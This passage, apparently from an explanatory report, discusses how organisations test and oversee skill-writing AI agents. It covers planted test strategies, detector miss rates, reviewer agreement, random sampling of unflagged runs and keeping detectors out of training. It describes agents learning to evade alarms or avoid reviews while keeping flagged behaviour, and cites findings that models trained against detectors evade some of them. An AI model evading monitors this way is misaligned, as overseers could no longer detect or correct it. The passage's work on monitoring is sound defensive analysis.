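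Automated checks can reduce the number of proposals that reach a person. *SkillsVote* (2026) allows only successful runs to change a skill and merges evidence for the same change into one proposal. This should remove many useless skills. *SoK* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents performed an average of 1.3 percentage points worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. But success is a poor test of safety, because a booking with two tickets counts as successful whenever the first flight is on time.

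*Skill-V* (2026) comes closer to what a baseline needs. It attaches a contract to each skill, linking the skill's purpose to behaviour that software can observe, and keeps testing the skill against new evidence. The travel manager's limits could serve as such a contract. A method in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) could help a reviewer who isn't sure which update changed the agent's behaviour. It keeps the skill document in storage but removes it from the agent's instructions, then runs the agent again. If the unfamiliar behaviour disappears, the skill is probably responsible.

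### Planting strategies the trigger doesn't know

An organisation can test its gate by planting strategies that reviewers should see but that the trigger has no specific rule for. They might come from past incidents, other teams' refusals or suggestions from people who know the work well. The test has five steps:

1. Make sure that none of the strategies appears in the detector's training data, the judge's instructions or the list of restricted actions.
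2. Have agents carry them out in a simulation, mixed with ordinary runs, so that no real traveller or warehouse worker is at risk.
3. Record whether each strategy raises an alarm and how many times the agent uses it first.
4. Put the flagged cases in the normal review queue without telling the reviewers which ones are planted.
5. Give some of the planted and ordinary cases to two reviewers separately and compare their decisions.

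Suppose the organisation plants 30 strategies and the trigger flags 24. The miss rate is 20%, but with so few strategies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. If reviewers recognise the danger in 18 of the 24, the gate as a whole stops 60% of the planted strategies. The 60% matters more than the miss rate, because flagging a strategy doesn't help if the reviewer approves it anyway.

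The time to detection can change the result again. Suppose the trigger flags ten strategies before their first use, 14 within 50 uses, and six not at all during a test of 200 uses. The average detection time for the 24 flagged strategies would leave out the six worst cases, which were never flagged. For an irreversible strategy, only an alarm before the first use can prevent all the harm, so by that standard the trigger missed 20 of the 30, or 67%.

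Reviewer agreement is easy to overestimate when most cases are acceptable. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 cases and each call ten of them material, but they choose only five of the same ones. They agree on 90 cases, which sounds good. But two people who each picked ten cases at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

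A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the reviewers probably disagree about what counts as material, so the organisation should discuss the disputed cases with them and clarify the baseline before it adjusts the detector.

Planted strategies are limited to those someone has already thought of, so an organisation also needs to look for strategies that nobody anticipated.

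### Sampling the runs that raised no alarm

The simplest way to look for missed strategies is to have people read a random sample of unflagged runs. Suppose they read 300 and find no material change. If the true share of material changes among unflagged runs is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs in the sample gives an approximation of this upper limit.

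A limit of 1% may be far too weak. In the earlier example, the agent handled 10,000 cases a day, of which ten were material changes. That limit would allow about 100 missed changes a day, ten times as many as the agent makes. Even if the trigger had stopped working and missed all ten, a sample of 300 cases would contain none of them about 74% of the time.

Larger samples quickly become expensive. The table assumes the same two reviewers and 15 minutes a run as before.

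| Runs read without finding a material change | True rate is probably below | Missed changes a day this would allow | Working days for two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 54 |
| 17,500 | 0.017% | 1.7 | 313 |

The last row corresponds to the 1.7 missed changes a day expected from the two-stage filter. Confirming that rate by random sampling alone would take both reviewers more than a working year, and the agent would probably have changed many times by then.

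The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every material change. If readers recognise only 75%, as in the planted test, the limit for 300 runs rises from 1% to about 1.3%. The sample has to cover the whole period. Three hundred runs from Monday provide no evidence about a strategy the agent adopts on Tuesday, so reading ten a day for a month would be better.

Reviewers can find more missed changes by concentrating on runs that scored just below the alarm threshold or had serious consequences. A tool such as Hodoscope can also point them to unusual groups of actions. But if they use half of the 300 readings for this targeted work, the random half gives a weaker limit of 2%. A sensible arrangement is to read a small random sample continuously to check for large failures, and to use targeted reading and planted strategies to look for rarer ones. No sample of practical size can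 show that the trigger never misses a strategy that could kill someone, which is another reason to put fixed restrictions on such strategies.

### Keeping the detector out of training

If the detector's score is added to the agent's reward to reduce alarms after reviewers refuse a strategy, the agent can learn to avoid the alarms without giving up the behaviour. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that language models trained against detectors of their internal activity learned to evade some kinds of detector but not others.

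The main argument for keeping the detector out of training is that the organisation needs it for measurement. If the number of alarms falls after ordinary retraining, the agent has probably stopped using some of the flagged strategies. If the agent was trained to lower the detector's score, the same fall could mean that the agent still uses those strategies in a form the detector doesn't recognise.

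It is reasonable to argue that training should take account of the real faults the detector has found, because otherwise the agent would keep trying the same refused strategies. The organisation can use these findings without using the detector's score. For example, it could penalise missed connections or train the agent on correct bookings that a person has checked. It should also keep a second detector only to measure the result, with no role in training or in choosing which version to release.

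The detector can still influence training indirectly. An agent that learns from live use, such as Cursor's, may receive a lower reward whenever a review delays its task. It could then learn to avoid reviews even though the detector isn't part of its reward. Leaving the delayed runs out of the training data would remove that penalty, but the agent would still learn from successful runs that the detector missed.

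Even careful retraining affects what the detector can measure. Suppose an agent has 100 unwanted habits, the detector finds 83 of them, and retraining removes exactly those. The agent is much safer, but the detector misses all 17 habits that remain. The organisation can find them only by other means, such as a different detector, complaints or reading unflagged runs.
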